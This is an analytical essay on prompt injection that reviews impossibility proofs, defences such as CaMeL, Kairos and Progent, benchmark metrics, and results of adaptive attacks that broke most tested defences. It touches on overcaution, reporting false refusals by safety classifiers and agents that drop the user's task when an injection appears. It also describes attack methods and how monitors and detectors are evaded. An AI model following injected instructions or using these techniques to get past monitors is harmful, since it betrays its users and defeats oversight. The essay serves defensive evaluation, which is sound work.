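Schneier links a paper to support his claim that injection is impossible to prevent. A reader commented that the paper was about jailbreaks and did not prove this. That description fits two papers. The more likely one is Vassilev's *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), because Vassilev works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had publicised the paper seven weeks before Schneier's post.

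Vassilev considers a policy that blocks unacceptable prompts, and a checker that certifies a statement about those prompts when it receives a valid proof. He then adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that a fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unprovable. The statement he uses is

$$K(x) > n,$$

where $K(x)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints the prompt $x$. There are infinitely many unacceptable prompts, since anyone can lengthen one by adding harmless words. Only finitely many programs have length $n$ or less, so the statement is true of infinitely many unacceptable prompts.

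If the checker could certify the statement for some prompt, a program could search through all prompts and proofs until it found a certified one, and print it. Writing down $n$ takes only about $\log_2 n$ bits and the rest of the program has a fixed length, so for large $n$ the whole program is shorter than $n$. The program would then print a prompt that no program that short can print, which is a contradiction. The checker can therefore never certify the statement, even where it is true.

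Vassilev's proof does not support the conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. In the proof, the checker cannot certify the length of the shortest program that prints a prompt, but that length has no bearing on whether the prompt is dangerous. The prompts in the proof also come from the set that the policy already blocks. The conclusion cannot hold for every policy, because a filter that rejects everything lets no attack through. A sound version of the argument would have to assume that the product accepts some legitimate requests and show that certain attacks are indistinguishable from them.

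If this is the paper, the commenter was also right about its scope. Vassilev analyses attacks typed into the main prompt, and his policy checks what a prompt contains. In an indirect injection, the content may be acceptable. For example, "Forward the payroll file to the accountant" is a normal request from the finance director but an attack if it comes from a stranger's email.

His practical argument is stronger. A modern model accepts such long inputs that no organisation could test every possible one, so passing a test never proves that a system will stay secure. He doesn't conclude that companies should stop using LLMs. According to Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026), he recommends constant red-teaming, continuous updates, and giving priority to limiting damage and recovering from attacks. In NIST's announcement (2026), he says the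 goal is to make new exploits cost more than attackers can spend.

The other candidate, Ball's *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), has a better-founded proof about filters. An attacker hides a harmful request in a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic device that takes a set amount of computation to open. The LLM has enough computing time to solve the puzzle, but a filter that runs much faster than the LLM does not, so it cannot tell the prompt from a harmless one. Assuming such puzzles exist, there are LLMs for which no efficient prompt filter works. Ball concludes that filters outside the model cannot make it safe. This proof too concerns harmful content, so it is mainly about jailbreaks. The same method might get a prompt injection past a filter, but the attack would succeed only if the agent solved a puzzle it found in an email and then followed the hidden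 instructions.

*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) examines wrappers, which rewrite each prompt before the model receives it. A wrapper $D$ is continuous if similar prompts produce similar rewrites, and it preserves utility if it leaves safe prompts unchanged. Take a series of safe prompts $x_1, x_2, \dots$ that come ever closer to a prompt $x$ on the border between safe and unsafe. Then

$$D(x) = \lim_{k \to \infty} D(x_k) = \lim_{k \to \infty} x_k = x,$$

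so the wrapper also passes the borderline prompt unchanged. If the danger rises steeply enough past the border, some clearly unsafe prompts get through as well. The proof excludes systems whose classifiers can reject or redirect a prompt, which most products can do.

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) does address injection. An attacker can always make a claim that, if true, would make the requested action appropriate. Suppose a supplier writes that it has changed its email address and needs last month's invoices at the new one. In one possible world the claim is true, and in another a thief wrote it. If the agent has the same evidence in both, it must act with the same probability $p$ in both, and therefore

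$$P(\text{attack succeeds}) = P(\text{legitimate request succeeds}) = p.$$

If an agent cannot tell a thief's message from a real supplier's, any policy that stops the thief also turns away the supplier. This result depends on what the agent can verify. If the supplier signed its messages with a cryptographic key, for example, the agent could tell the two apart. According to the paper, its theorem does not establish whether indistinguishable cases will always exist.

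This proof is the most useful one for builders, but it offers little support for replacing the LLM with a person. A clerk with only the same email faces the same choice. The clerk does better by phoning the supplier, and a product can require an equivalent check before it acts.

Pant and colleagues find a similar limit by looking inside the model, but they state that their result doesn't make all defences equally ineffective. By contrast, *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves that the system around the model can add protection. It describes a fence, a monitor that withdraws every tool an injection could call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text. The injection is then harmless whatever plan the agent was following, even if that plan sends data out through a tool that injections cannot reach.

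The guarantee covers injections that make a single tool call. If an injection can make the agent run a whole program, a fence suffices only inside a sandbox. An assistant that serves one request after another must also regain access to its tools between requests, and the proof for that case assumes that the model eventually stops following the injection.

"Impossible in the general case" therefore fairly describes filters and any agent that must act on claims it cannot check. But this does not mean that attackers can make every product containing an LLM cause its worst outcome. The case for leaving the LLM out of a particular product still depends on whether something other than the model can rule that outcome out.

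### How far the replies go

In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, a January 2026 essay for IEEE Spectrum, Schneier and Barath Raghavan consider LLMs far more gullible than people. Defenders of deployment often point out that people are gullible too, and the essay includes the example of a scammer who phoned fast-food restaurants posing as a police officer and persuaded managers to strip-search employees. But a worker who finds a request odd tends to stop and ask the boss, while an LLM "will just make the call".

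The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* rejects the comparison with scams, because scams exploit human inattention, which training can reduce, whereas injection exploits a technical flaw that the vendor has to fix. That difference matters for deciding who is responsible, but it doesn't show whether a person or an LLM would leak more files. To find out, a company would have to compare a clerk and an LLM in the same job, with the same access and the same attackers. If the LLM did no worse, even when one attack can reach every copy, the comparison with scams would answer the argument against using an LLM wherever a person is the only alternative. It wouldn't answer that argument where a fixed form and a database could do the work, because a form can't be persuaded by what someone types into it.

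Another reply is that employees will use the tools anyway. Security Boulevard's *Gartner's AI Browser Ban* (2025) calls a blanket ban futile because AI browsers have already spread throughout companies. An analyst quoted in ITPro's *Are AI browsers a golden opportunity for business* attributes their high adoption to how quickly they do "drudge work". If a company offers no assistant, some staff may paste confidential emails into assistants on their personal accounts, where the company can neither limit nor log their use. This is a good reason to provide an approved tool along with any ban, but it does not make an intolerable outcome acceptable in that tool. The argument also has little bearing on products that a company builds for customers.

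Lower attack rates make LLMs acceptable in more products, but not in all of them. On a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, the chance of breaking Opus 5 within 15 attempts was 2.0%, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic also reported no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. These figures weaken objections based on high attack rates, such as The Decoder's earlier case against using agents for banking, which cited targeted attacks that beat Opus 4.5 more than 30% of the time. But the police force cannot accept a 2% chance, and 129 scenarios without a successful attack don't show that the next attack will fail.

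The best argument against leaving LLMs out is that a narrower product may keep most of the value. IBM's *How to prevent prompt injection attacks* concedes that avoiding LLMs is the only way to prevent injection, but argues that organisations need not give up the benefits of LLMs. Schneier and Raghavan suggest that an agent can be only two of fast, smart and secure. For a drive-through restaurant, they would choose fast and secure, using a model that is trained narrowly on food orders and passes everything else to a manager.

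This answers the argument by conceding that it holds for the broader product. Even with narrow training, a customer might still get the model to behave strangely. The cash is safe because the ordering software has no command that opens the drawer.

### Products that give up one ability

OpenAI advises Atlas users to browse in logged-out mode when they can, so that the agent visits websites without access to their accounts. A hostile page that hijacks the agent then cannot read the user's mail or charge a saved card, though the hijacked agent can still leak whatever the user typed into the request. Logged-out mode suits tasks such as comparing prices or researching a holiday, but an email assistant needs access to the mailbox.

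A read-only email assistant would summarise messages and draft replies, and the user would copy and send the drafts. An attacker could still plant a lie in a summary or draft, but could not send mail from the user's account. As well as removing the send button, the builder has to stop data leaking through web addresses and remote images.

With a fence, the assistant could keep its send function until it opened the first message from outside. For example, it could arrange a meeting among colleagues, then lose the ability to send once it started on the inbox. The user would regain automatic replies for purely internal work. The company would have to be sure which messages, files and text forwarded by colleagues were internal.

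A builder can also keep the tools and remove the untrusted content. An assistant that searches only policies written by named staff can answer questions about parental leave and file a leave request. The hard part is keeping outsiders' text out of that collection. This design also doesn't stop a hostile employee from typing an attack directly.

The police force could combine these limits. An LLM could answer general questions about the witness scheme and draft covering letters without receiving any addresses. An officer from another agency would request an address through an authenticated form, a second officer would approve the request, and ordinary software would send the address.

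## How much usefulness defences cost

Most companies would rather keep the email assistant than do without it, but nearly every safeguard makes it less useful. An assistant that must fix its plan before reading a to-do list cannot work through the tasks on it, and holding a message delays it by ten minutes. People who favour hardening the model argue that strict limits make a product hardly worth using. Supporters of strict limits answer that few everyday tasks need the freedom those limits remove. Test results support each side on some kinds of task.

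### What to measure

Benign utility is the share of ordinary tasks an agent completes when nobody is attacking. Utility under attack is the share of the user's tasks it completes during an attack, and the attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. A low attack success rate means little without the other two figures. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *AgentCanary* that an agent may stay safe by refusing the user's whole task, or avoid harm without recognising the attack. Their benchmark therefore scores the outcome, the agent's awareness of the attack and the completed work separately.

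Utility under attack also shows how easily an outsider can stop a product from working. If a detector aborts the morning summary whenever it finds an injection, anyone can disable the email assistant by sending an email that contains one.

A false refusal occurs when a safeguard blocks a legitimate request or action. Safeguards also add delay and computation, which developers often measure in tokens. When Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that click on screens, their version used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. A version of FIDES was about as useful but used 29.6 times as many, because it resent the full history to the planner at every step.

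Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Security Bench (ASB)*, combine usefulness and security in one number, net resilient performance:

$$\mathrm{NRP} = \mathrm{PNA} \times (1 - \mathrm{ASR}).$$

PNA, "performance under no attack", measures benign utility, and ASR is the attack success rate. In 2024 tests, only 19% of attacks on Mixtral-8x7B succeeded, but the model scored zero because it completed no tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed every task and got the top score, 43.56 out of 100, although 56% of attacks on it succeeded. A buyer who saw only the ranking would not know about that vulnerability.

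The formula also fixes how usefulness is weighed against security. Reducing the attack success rate from 10% to 0.1% makes successful attacks a hundred times rarer but raises the score by only 11%, about the same as raising benign utility from 80% to 89%. That weighting may suit an assistant that books meeting rooms, but not one that pays invoices.

*MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (2025) uses the same name for a formula that replaces benign utility with utility under attack, because some attacks create situations that ordinary tests lack, such as a malicious tool advertised as the best choice. The two versions can rank the same defences differently, so a score is hard to interpret without its formula.

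### AgentDojo

Many of these comparisons use the benchmark that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, introduced a year before Debenedetti and others published CaMeL. It simulates an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. Agents receive 97 tasks, such as counting the day's appointments or paying a bill from a text file. Within each setting, the benchmark pairs every user task with every attacker's goal, which gives

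$$40 \cdot 6 + 21 \cdot 5 + 20 \cdot 7 + 16 \cdot 9 = 629$$

attack cases. The office suite, for example, has 40 tasks and six goals, one of which is to send the user's Facebook security code to the attacker.

The simulated emails, files and web pages contain slots for injections in places an outsider could plausibly control. Each task comes with a correct sequence of tool calls, so the designers know which content the agent will read and can put the injection there. The standard attack is an instruction to do the attacker's task before the original one, presented as an important message from the user.

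Ordinary programs check the results. One function compares the agent's answer and the state of the simulated accounts with what the user wanted. Another checks whether the attacker achieved their goal, such as getting the code sent to their address. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using an LLM as the judge because an injection that fooled the agent might also fool the judge. These checks can also be wrong. Garby and colleagues describe a travel case in which an agent that merely quotes hotel reviews word for word counts as hijacked, because the check looks for matching text.

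The scores from 2024 are out of date. At the time, no model completed more than 66% of the tasks, even without an attack. But two findings are still useful. Several defences increased benign utility, presumably because they drew the model's attention back to the user's request. In 17% of the attack cases, the tools needed for the user's task were enough to carry out the attack, so removing an agent's unnecessary tools cannot stop those attacks.

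### Kairos and its rivals

In *KAIROS*, Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of defence on AgentDojo, including their own. Kairos runs the agent in a virtual machine, and a monitor must approve every change to the user's files and every network request. The operator writes a policy that lists trusted sources, sensitive data and who may receive that data. The monitor releases an action if its important details, such as the recipient, come from a trusted source and the policy allows the data to go to that destination.

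The monitor holds most other actions without stopping the agent. It applies file changes to a temporary copy, delays outgoing requests and lets the agent continue as if both had succeeded. Before a held action becomes irreversible, a separate LLM reviews the user's task and what the agent has done since, then releases or refuses the action. Suppose a hostile guide leads a coding agent to install a script that runs whenever the agent saves its work to the project's history. The script might be harmless, so the monitor holds the installation. When the agent next saves its work, the script tries to send out a private key. The policy blocks the transfer, and the attempt gives the LLM strong evidence for discarding the script.

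All the defences in the table ran in the same test software with GPT-4.1 as the agent. Sandwiching repeats the user's request after each piece of untrusted text, while spotlighting marks that text as data. The detector is a small classifier that looks for injections in tool results. For each task, Progent has an LLM write a policy that restricts which tools the agent may call.

| Defence | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success | NRP |
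|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 59.8% | 47.0% | 43.8 |
| Sandwiching | 87.6% | 63.7% | 44.6% | 48.5 |
| Spotlighting | 81.7% | 54.2% | 49.2% | 41.5 |
| Detector | 40.1% | 24.0% | 9.5% | 36.3 |
| Progent | 78.2% | 57.6% | 11.5% | 69.2 |
| CaMeL | 38.0% | 40.7% | 0.2% | 37.9 |
| Kairos | 85.1% | 69.5% | 2.7% | 82.8 |

Sandwiching and spotlighting kept the agent useful but barely reduced attacks. The detector and CaMeL each stopped most attacks, but with either one the agent finished fewer than half of the benign tasks. Progent reduced the agent's usefulness only slightly but let through about one attack in nine.

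CaMeL stopped nearly every attack but did worse on net resilient performance than an agent with no defence. The formula from *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* reverses that order, giving CaMeL 40.6 and the undefended agent 31.7 on the same results.

Kairos was the only defence in the comparison that combined a low attack success rate with nearly full usefulness. About half of that usefulness depends on the LLM that judges held actions. When Hempel and colleagues refused everything the policy could not approve alone, benign utility fell from 85.1% to 42.7%, while attack success hardly changed. This supports the complaint that strict rules block a lot of legitimate work. Kairos recovers that work by relying on a model that reads untrusted text, so an attacker may be able to persuade the model. Kairos guarantees that no action takes effect until the monitor releases it, but the monitor may still release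 the wrong ones.

Hempel and colleagues tested their own system and ran each configuration once. With 97 tasks, a result near 80% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so Kairos's small lead over the undefended agent in benign utility could easily be chance. AgentDojo's tools are also simulated. Kairos received named tool calls through an adapter, but in real use it would have access only to files and network requests, which reveal less about what the agent is doing. No person was available to approve blocked actions, which puts any defence designed to request approval at a disadvantage.

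### Open-ended tasks

An AgentDojo task is usually clear from the start about what the agent has to do. *AgentDyn* (2026) has 560 attack cases and 60 tasks in which the agent must change its plan as it gets new information. Hempel and colleagues ran Kairos on AgentDyn with GPT-4o and took the other results from the benchmark's own evaluation.

| Defence | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success |
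|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Sandwiching | 63.3% | 56.1% | 31.2% |
| Spotlighting | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| Detector | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| Kairos | 51.7% | 37.1% | 1.7% |

Without an attack, the agent completed four of the 60 tasks with Progent and none with the detector. Hempel and colleagues left CaMeL out because it fixes its program before the task begins. With Kairos, the agent completed 31 tasks, one fewer than with no defence, but it lost about a third of its usefulness under attack. Later steps sometimes depended on an action that the monitor was still holding. Tasks that had to continue past one held action kept 90% of their usefulness, and those that continued past two or more kept 62%.

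Hardened models may lose usefulness on such tasks too. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, completed about 80% of tasks on AgentDojo but 53.4% on AgentDyn. Attacks on it succeeded 1.9% of the time on AgentDojo and 9.0% on AgentDyn. Undefended GPT-4o completed about 50% of tasks on both benchmarks, so AgentDyn is not harder for every model. But SecAlign and GPT-4o are different models, so SecAlign's drop may reflect its general abilities and not its security training.

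The cost of a strict defence therefore depends heavily on how much of a product's work is open-ended. If a share $w$ of requests is open-ended, overall utility is

$$U = (1 - w)\,U_{\text{fixed}} + w\,U_{\text{open}}.$$

With Progent's two benign results, $U$ is 71% if a tenth of requests are open-ended and 42% if half are. These figures are rough because the agents in the two tests used different models. Two builders can reasonably disagree about Progent based on the same results because their customers ask for different things.

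### Why CaMeL's results vary

Other researchers have also found that CaMeL greatly reduces usefulness. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of AgentDojo's 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that it completed only 29 of the 97 benign tasks, compared with 59 for the paper's own system. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL blocked every attack when its policy checks were on, but its utility collapsed.

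The developers of competing systems produced all these results, and CaMeL is unusually sensitive to how testers set it up. Its privileged LLM must write code to process a tool's output before seeing that output, so it needs to know the format. AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions omit the format. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), CaMeL's developers added the formats for their own evaluation, and CaMeL is reasonably useful only with them. A test without them would therefore understate its usefulness. The paper describes adding the formats as a modest job that a builder does once for each set of tools.

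How useful an agent remains under CaMeL also depends on the model. *MetaPermit* (2026) ran CaMeL on MiniMax-M2.7 without special adjustments and found 5,581 attack cases in which CaMeL stopped the attack but left the user's task unfinished. In 4,706 of them, the agent made no more than two tool calls and then stopped with an ordinary message. Sometimes it recognised the injection but abandoned the user's task too. Such failures depend partly on whether the model reliably writes programs in the form CaMeL expects. In Hempel and colleagues' tests, CaMeL's benign utility ranged from 26.5% to 40.4% across three models, although the lowest figure came from a model that completed only 29.8% of tasks with no defence.

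Results of 30% to 40% are therefore a reason for caution about using CaMeL as it comes, but a company that writes good tool descriptions and policies should do better, though it has to count that work among the defence's drawbacks. CaMeL also uses about 2.8 times the input tokens and 2.7 times the output tokens of an ordinary agent, according to its developers' figures, which Hempel and colleagues cite. Kairos added 17.7% to the token count without an attack and 33.6% with one.

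### Setting the threshold

Many safeguards give each action a risk score and block it if the score exceeds a limit. Raising the limit lets through more legitimate work but also more attacks. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) studies a version in which all the steps of a task share one risk budget.

Their system, TAS, gives each step a cost based on fixed rules and an LLM's judgement. The rules look at such things as secrets in the text and outside recipients. Before a step, TAS samples several possible outcomes and takes a weighted average of the worst ones, so that a small chance of disaster does not disappear among harmless outcomes. It allows the step if this estimate, $\widehat{M}_t$, fits into what is left of the budget:

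$$\widehat{M}_t \le B - C_t,$$

where $B$ is the budget for the whole task and $C_t$ is the cost of the steps so far. If the step does not fit, TAS goes back and tries another action. After several failures, perhaps three, it ends the task with a safe standard reply. In the email assistant, reading the inbox might use little of the budget and opening the payroll file much more, which would leave too little for a message to a stranger.

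A looser budget increased usefulness on all four models that Pan and colleagues tested, but it let more harmful steps through. They suggest a budget of about 20, but that number depends on their scoring scale, so a builder with a different product would have to find its own budget.

With GPT-5.2 on AgentDojo, TAS cut attack success from 6.78% to 1.36%, while task completion fell only from 76.91% to 76.43%. On Agent Security Bench, however, indirect injections still succeeded 42.25% of the time against the same model with TAS. A builder who chose the budget from the AgentDojo results alone would badly underestimate the remaining risk.

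Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Reducing both requires better information, which Kairos gets by waiting to see what a held action leads to. Foerster and colleagues faced the same trade-off when they tried to detect fake cookie banners. A narrowly targeted check caused few false alarms but missed other attacks, and a broader one made the agent much less useful.

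### Refusing honest users

When the user may be the attacker, a safeguard has to check the user's own requests, and it sometimes wrongly blocks honest people who make similar ones. Anthropic has published figures for two generations of classifiers that screen conversations with Claude for jailbreaks.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first generation of classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations, or about 19 more refusals, and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a design that needs less computation. Anthropic tested it on live traffic for a month in a shadow deployment, where classifiers record decisions without affecting the replies, and it would have refused 0.05% of queries. Red-teamers found no single method that made the protected model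 answer all eight test questions with even half the detail of an unprotected one.

The improvement is probably real, but the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. The first refusal figure is an increase measured across conversations, while the second is a total measured across queries. The newer design's reported computing overhead of 3.5% is relative to the previous generation of classifiers, not to a model without classifiers.

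Even at a refusal rate of 0.05%, most refusals can be mistakes. Suppose one query in 100,000 is a real jailbreak attempt. The classifier refuses 50 queries in every 100,000, so at least 49 of those come from honest users. That may be acceptable if a refusal only briefly annoys those users and a successful jailbreak could help someone build a weapon. It is harder to accept if the refusals fall mainly on one group, such as chemists whose ordinary questions resemble dangerous ones, and an average over all traffic would not show that pattern.

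### Three defences for the email assistant

The best defence also depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose a company can choose between three hypothetical defences for its email assistant. With a hardened model, the assistant completes 85% of requests and 2% of attacks succeed. Adding a monitor that holds risky actions lowers the completion rate to 78% and the attack success rate to 0.2%. A fixed plan with strict policies completes 40% of requests and stops every attack. For simplicity, the example assumes that attacks don't change the share of requests completed.

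If a completed request is worth $v$ and a successful attack costs $h$, the average value of a request is

$$V = u\,v - f\,a\,h,$$

where $u$ is the share of requests completed, $f$ is the share that meet an attack and $a$ is the attack success rate. Let a completed request save £1 of staff time and a successful attack cost £20,000. The table gives the value of 100,000 requests.

| Requests that meet an attack | Hardened model | Model and monitor | Fixed plan |
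|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | £84,600 | £77,960 | £40,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | £45,000 | £74,000 | £40,000 |
| 1 in 50 | −£715,000 | −£2,000 | £40,000 |

The hardened model is the best choice when fewer than about one request in 5,100 involves an attack. The monitor is best between that rate and about one in 105, and the fixed plan is best at higher rates. The hardened model would score highest on net resilient performance in every row, with 83.3 against 77.8 for the monitor and 40 for the fixed plan, because the formula ignores how often attacks happen and how much harm they do.

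A higher loss has the same effect as more frequent attacks. If a successful attack cost £2 million, the monitor would already be the better choice at about one attack in 500,000 requests. Attacks can also become more frequent after launch, because a product that is profitable to exploit will attract more attackers. The calculation does not work for losses that a company could not accept for any amount of money.

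### A test that could settle the dispute

AgentDojo alone cannot settle the disagreement over how much defences reduce usefulness, because the answer depends on which tasks people bring to a product. A better test would start with a large random sample of real requests to one product, including broad and badly worded ones, with private details removed. Estimating benign utility to within two percentage points takes about 1,500 requests if the true figure is near 80%.

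Every defence would run on the same underlying model, except those that consist of retraining it. The supporters of each approach would set up their own system, so that nobody tests CaMeL without the tool descriptions it needs. Each group would have the same number of hours, because a company has to pay for set-up work. Every system would face attackers with the same number of attempts and the same knowledge of the defence. The testers would vary each adjustable threshold and publish the resulting curve, along with delay, computing costs and the number of times the system asked the user for approval.

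Models hardened with GPT-Red or PIPETTE need the same test, since only their developers have reported that they stay useful.

If a product with strict limits completed nearly as many real requests as one that relied on a hardened model, with fewer successful attacks and tolerable setup work, its builder would have little reason to leave the limits out. If it completed half as many, the builder would have to decide whether the extra security was worth the lost work, and for a general-purpose agent it often would not be. Strict limits might also work well for most requests but fail on open-ended ones. The builder could then apply them by default and offer open-ended work as a separate mode with less access to private data.

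## What attack success rates show about real attackers

The example of three defences for the email assistant used attack success rates of 2% and 0.2% as if they were known. In practice, builders take such figures from tests, usually the developer's own, and a real attacker may behave differently from the one in the test. Supporters of hardening can point to rates that fell more than tenfold from one model to the next. Supporters of external limits reply that attack success rates against earlier defences were also near zero until someone made a serious effort to break them.

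### Twelve defences, attacked again

The main evidence for that reply comes from Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The researchers, some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, typically after testing with a fixed list of known attacks or with a general-purpose attack program that had little computing power and was not adapted to the defence.

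An adaptive attacker changes the attack after seeing how the defence responds. Nasr and colleagues describe a loop in which the attacker proposes candidate texts, runs them against the defended system, and uses the ones that came closest to working to propose better ones. They ran this loop with three kinds of program. One used the model's internal calculations to estimate which changes of wording would help, one trained an LLM by reinforcement learning to write attacks, and one had an LLM repeatedly rewrite the best candidates. They also held an online competition with more than 500 people. For each defence, they chose the method they expected to work best.

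| Defence | What it does | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, sandwiching | Change the prompt to emphasise the user's request | over 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised instruction against jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to resist jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to resist injections | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to resist injections | 96% |
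| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detect hostile text | over 90% |
| PIGuard | Detects hostile text | 71% |
| MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's request and compares its actions | 95% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input distracts a model from a secret task | every case |

A fixed test can make a defense look much stronger than it is. About 2% of AgentDojo's standard injections worked against Meta SecAlign, but the rewriting program succeeded 96% of the time on the same benchmark. Against spotlighting and sandwiching, the program raised the success rate from as little as 1% to over 95%.

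The detectors failed partly because many successful injections contained nothing obviously hostile. One was a note claiming that company policy required staff to log each calendar change by deleting a temporary file. A detector strict enough to flag that note would also flag a lot of ordinary office email.

These rates are for a very well-equipped attacker. Nasr and colleagues assumed plenty of computing power, and their program had access to each detector's confidence score, which a closed product would not normally reveal. But the defences also failed against attackers with less information. A program given no information about MELON still beat it 76% of the time. Human competitors got limited feedback, yet between them they succeeded in every case the researchers examined, including a selected set of scenarios in which the rewriting program succeeded in only 69%.

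All twelve defences depend on how a model responds to text. Nasr and colleagues did not attack CaMeL or any other system in which ordinary code forbids an action, so their results give no reason to doubt such limits. The results also don't show that every hardened model would fail. Nasr and colleagues note that adversarial training made image-recognition models meaningfully robust only when developers generated new attacks during training. OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red in roughly that way, whereas SecAlign's training used attacks prepared beforehand.

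A low attack success rate against a fixed list of attacks is very weak evidence that a defence will withstand an attacker who can adapt. Nasr and colleagues add that even an adaptive test cannot prove that a defence is robust, only that testers tried as hard as they could to break it and failed.

### Three adaptive tests of Claude Opus 5

Anthropic cites that warning in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a report of test results published with the model in July. Anthropic used Shade, an automated attack tool from the security firm Gray Swan, to attack the model in coding tasks and tasks where it operates a graphical interface. For browser agents, Anthropic used attacks by professional red-teamers in 129 environments that the model had not seen in training. A program in each environment checked whether the attack had worked.

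The table gives the results for Opus 5 with extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it acts. The first two tests used probes as safeguards, and the browser test used auto mode, which adds an action classifier.

| Test | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken | Successful attempts with safeguards | Scenarios broken with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
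| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Graphical interface | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Browser | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

Attempts succeeded at almost the same rate in the first two tests, but the successes were spread very differently. The 45 or so in coding came from 13 scenarios, a third of the total, while the 15 or so in the graphical interface all came from one scenario out of 14. A patient attacker would therefore find far more openings in the coding agent, but a company that saw only the attempt-level rates would think the two uses equally risky.

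Probes did not always reduce the number of broken scenarios. Against Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, the attacker broke 11 coding scenarios with probes and eight without, although slightly fewer attempts succeeded with probes. With so few successes, one lucky attempt can add a scenario to the count, so small differences between these figures mean little.

The card also reports results on a benchmark of indirect injections that Gray Swan built with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and several model developers. The benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks from a red-teaming competition, selected because they worked against several models. It measures the probability that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts. Because the attacks are fixed, the benchmark has the weakness that Nasr and colleagues describe, but it tests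 every model on the same attacks.

The next table compares four Claude models without extra safeguards. The first column gives the probability of success within 15 attempts, and the others give the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Model | Gray Swan benchmark | Coding | Graphical interface | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 2.0% | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |
| Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% |
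| Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |
| Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |

Mythos 5 did well on the Gray Swan benchmark, but in the browser test attackers succeeded in 29.7% of attempts and broke 71 of the 129 environments. Sonnet 5 resisted attacks best in the browser test, despite coming last on the benchmark. A company that used the benchmark to choose between these two models for an unprotected browser agent would have picked Mythos 5, even though browser attacks succeeded against it about thirty times as often as against Sonnet 5.

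Settings also affect attack success rates. Without extended thinking, the rate for Opus 4.8 rose from 7.03% to 17.44% in coding but fell from 31.5% to 17.8% in the browser. A rate measured in one setting may therefore be a poor guide to another, even for the same model.

### From one attempt to many

A real attacker can often try again. If every attempt succeeds with the same probability $a$, whatever happened before, the probability of at least one success within $k$ attempts is

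$$P_k = 1 - (1-a)^k.$$

A single attempt from the Gray Swan benchmark succeeds against GPT-5.6 Sol 3.1% of the time. For 15 attempts, the formula gives $1 - 0.969^{15}$, or about 38%, but the measured rate was 20.0%.

The formula gives too high a figure because successes cluster. Some scenarios are easy to attack and others almost impossible, so a run of failures is a sign that the next attempt will probably fail too. If $p_s$ is the probability that an attempt succeeds in scenario $s$, and $\bar{p}$ is the average over $S$ scenarios, then

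$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\bigl[1-(1-p_s)^k\bigr] \;\le\; 1-(1-\bar{p})^k.$$

For more than one attempt, the two sides are equal only if every scenario is equally vulnerable. GPT-5.6 Sol's results would fit a simple case in which 22% of scenarios are vulnerable, each attempt there succeeds 14% of the time, and the other 78% are immune. Another 15 attempts would then raise the total from 20% to only 22%, whereas it would reach 61% if attempts were independent and succeeded at the same average rate in every scenario.

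Other tests show the same pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives rates for 1, 10 and 100 attempts on an earlier Gray Swan test. VentureBeat gives Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface. For Opus 5, the table gives the average success rate per attempt and the share of scenarios broken.

| Model and test | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Success if attempts were independent | Measured success |
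|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | nearly 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 68% | 32.5% |
| Opus 5, graphical interface | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7.1% |
| Opus 5, browser | 3.70% | 10 | 31% | 8.5% |

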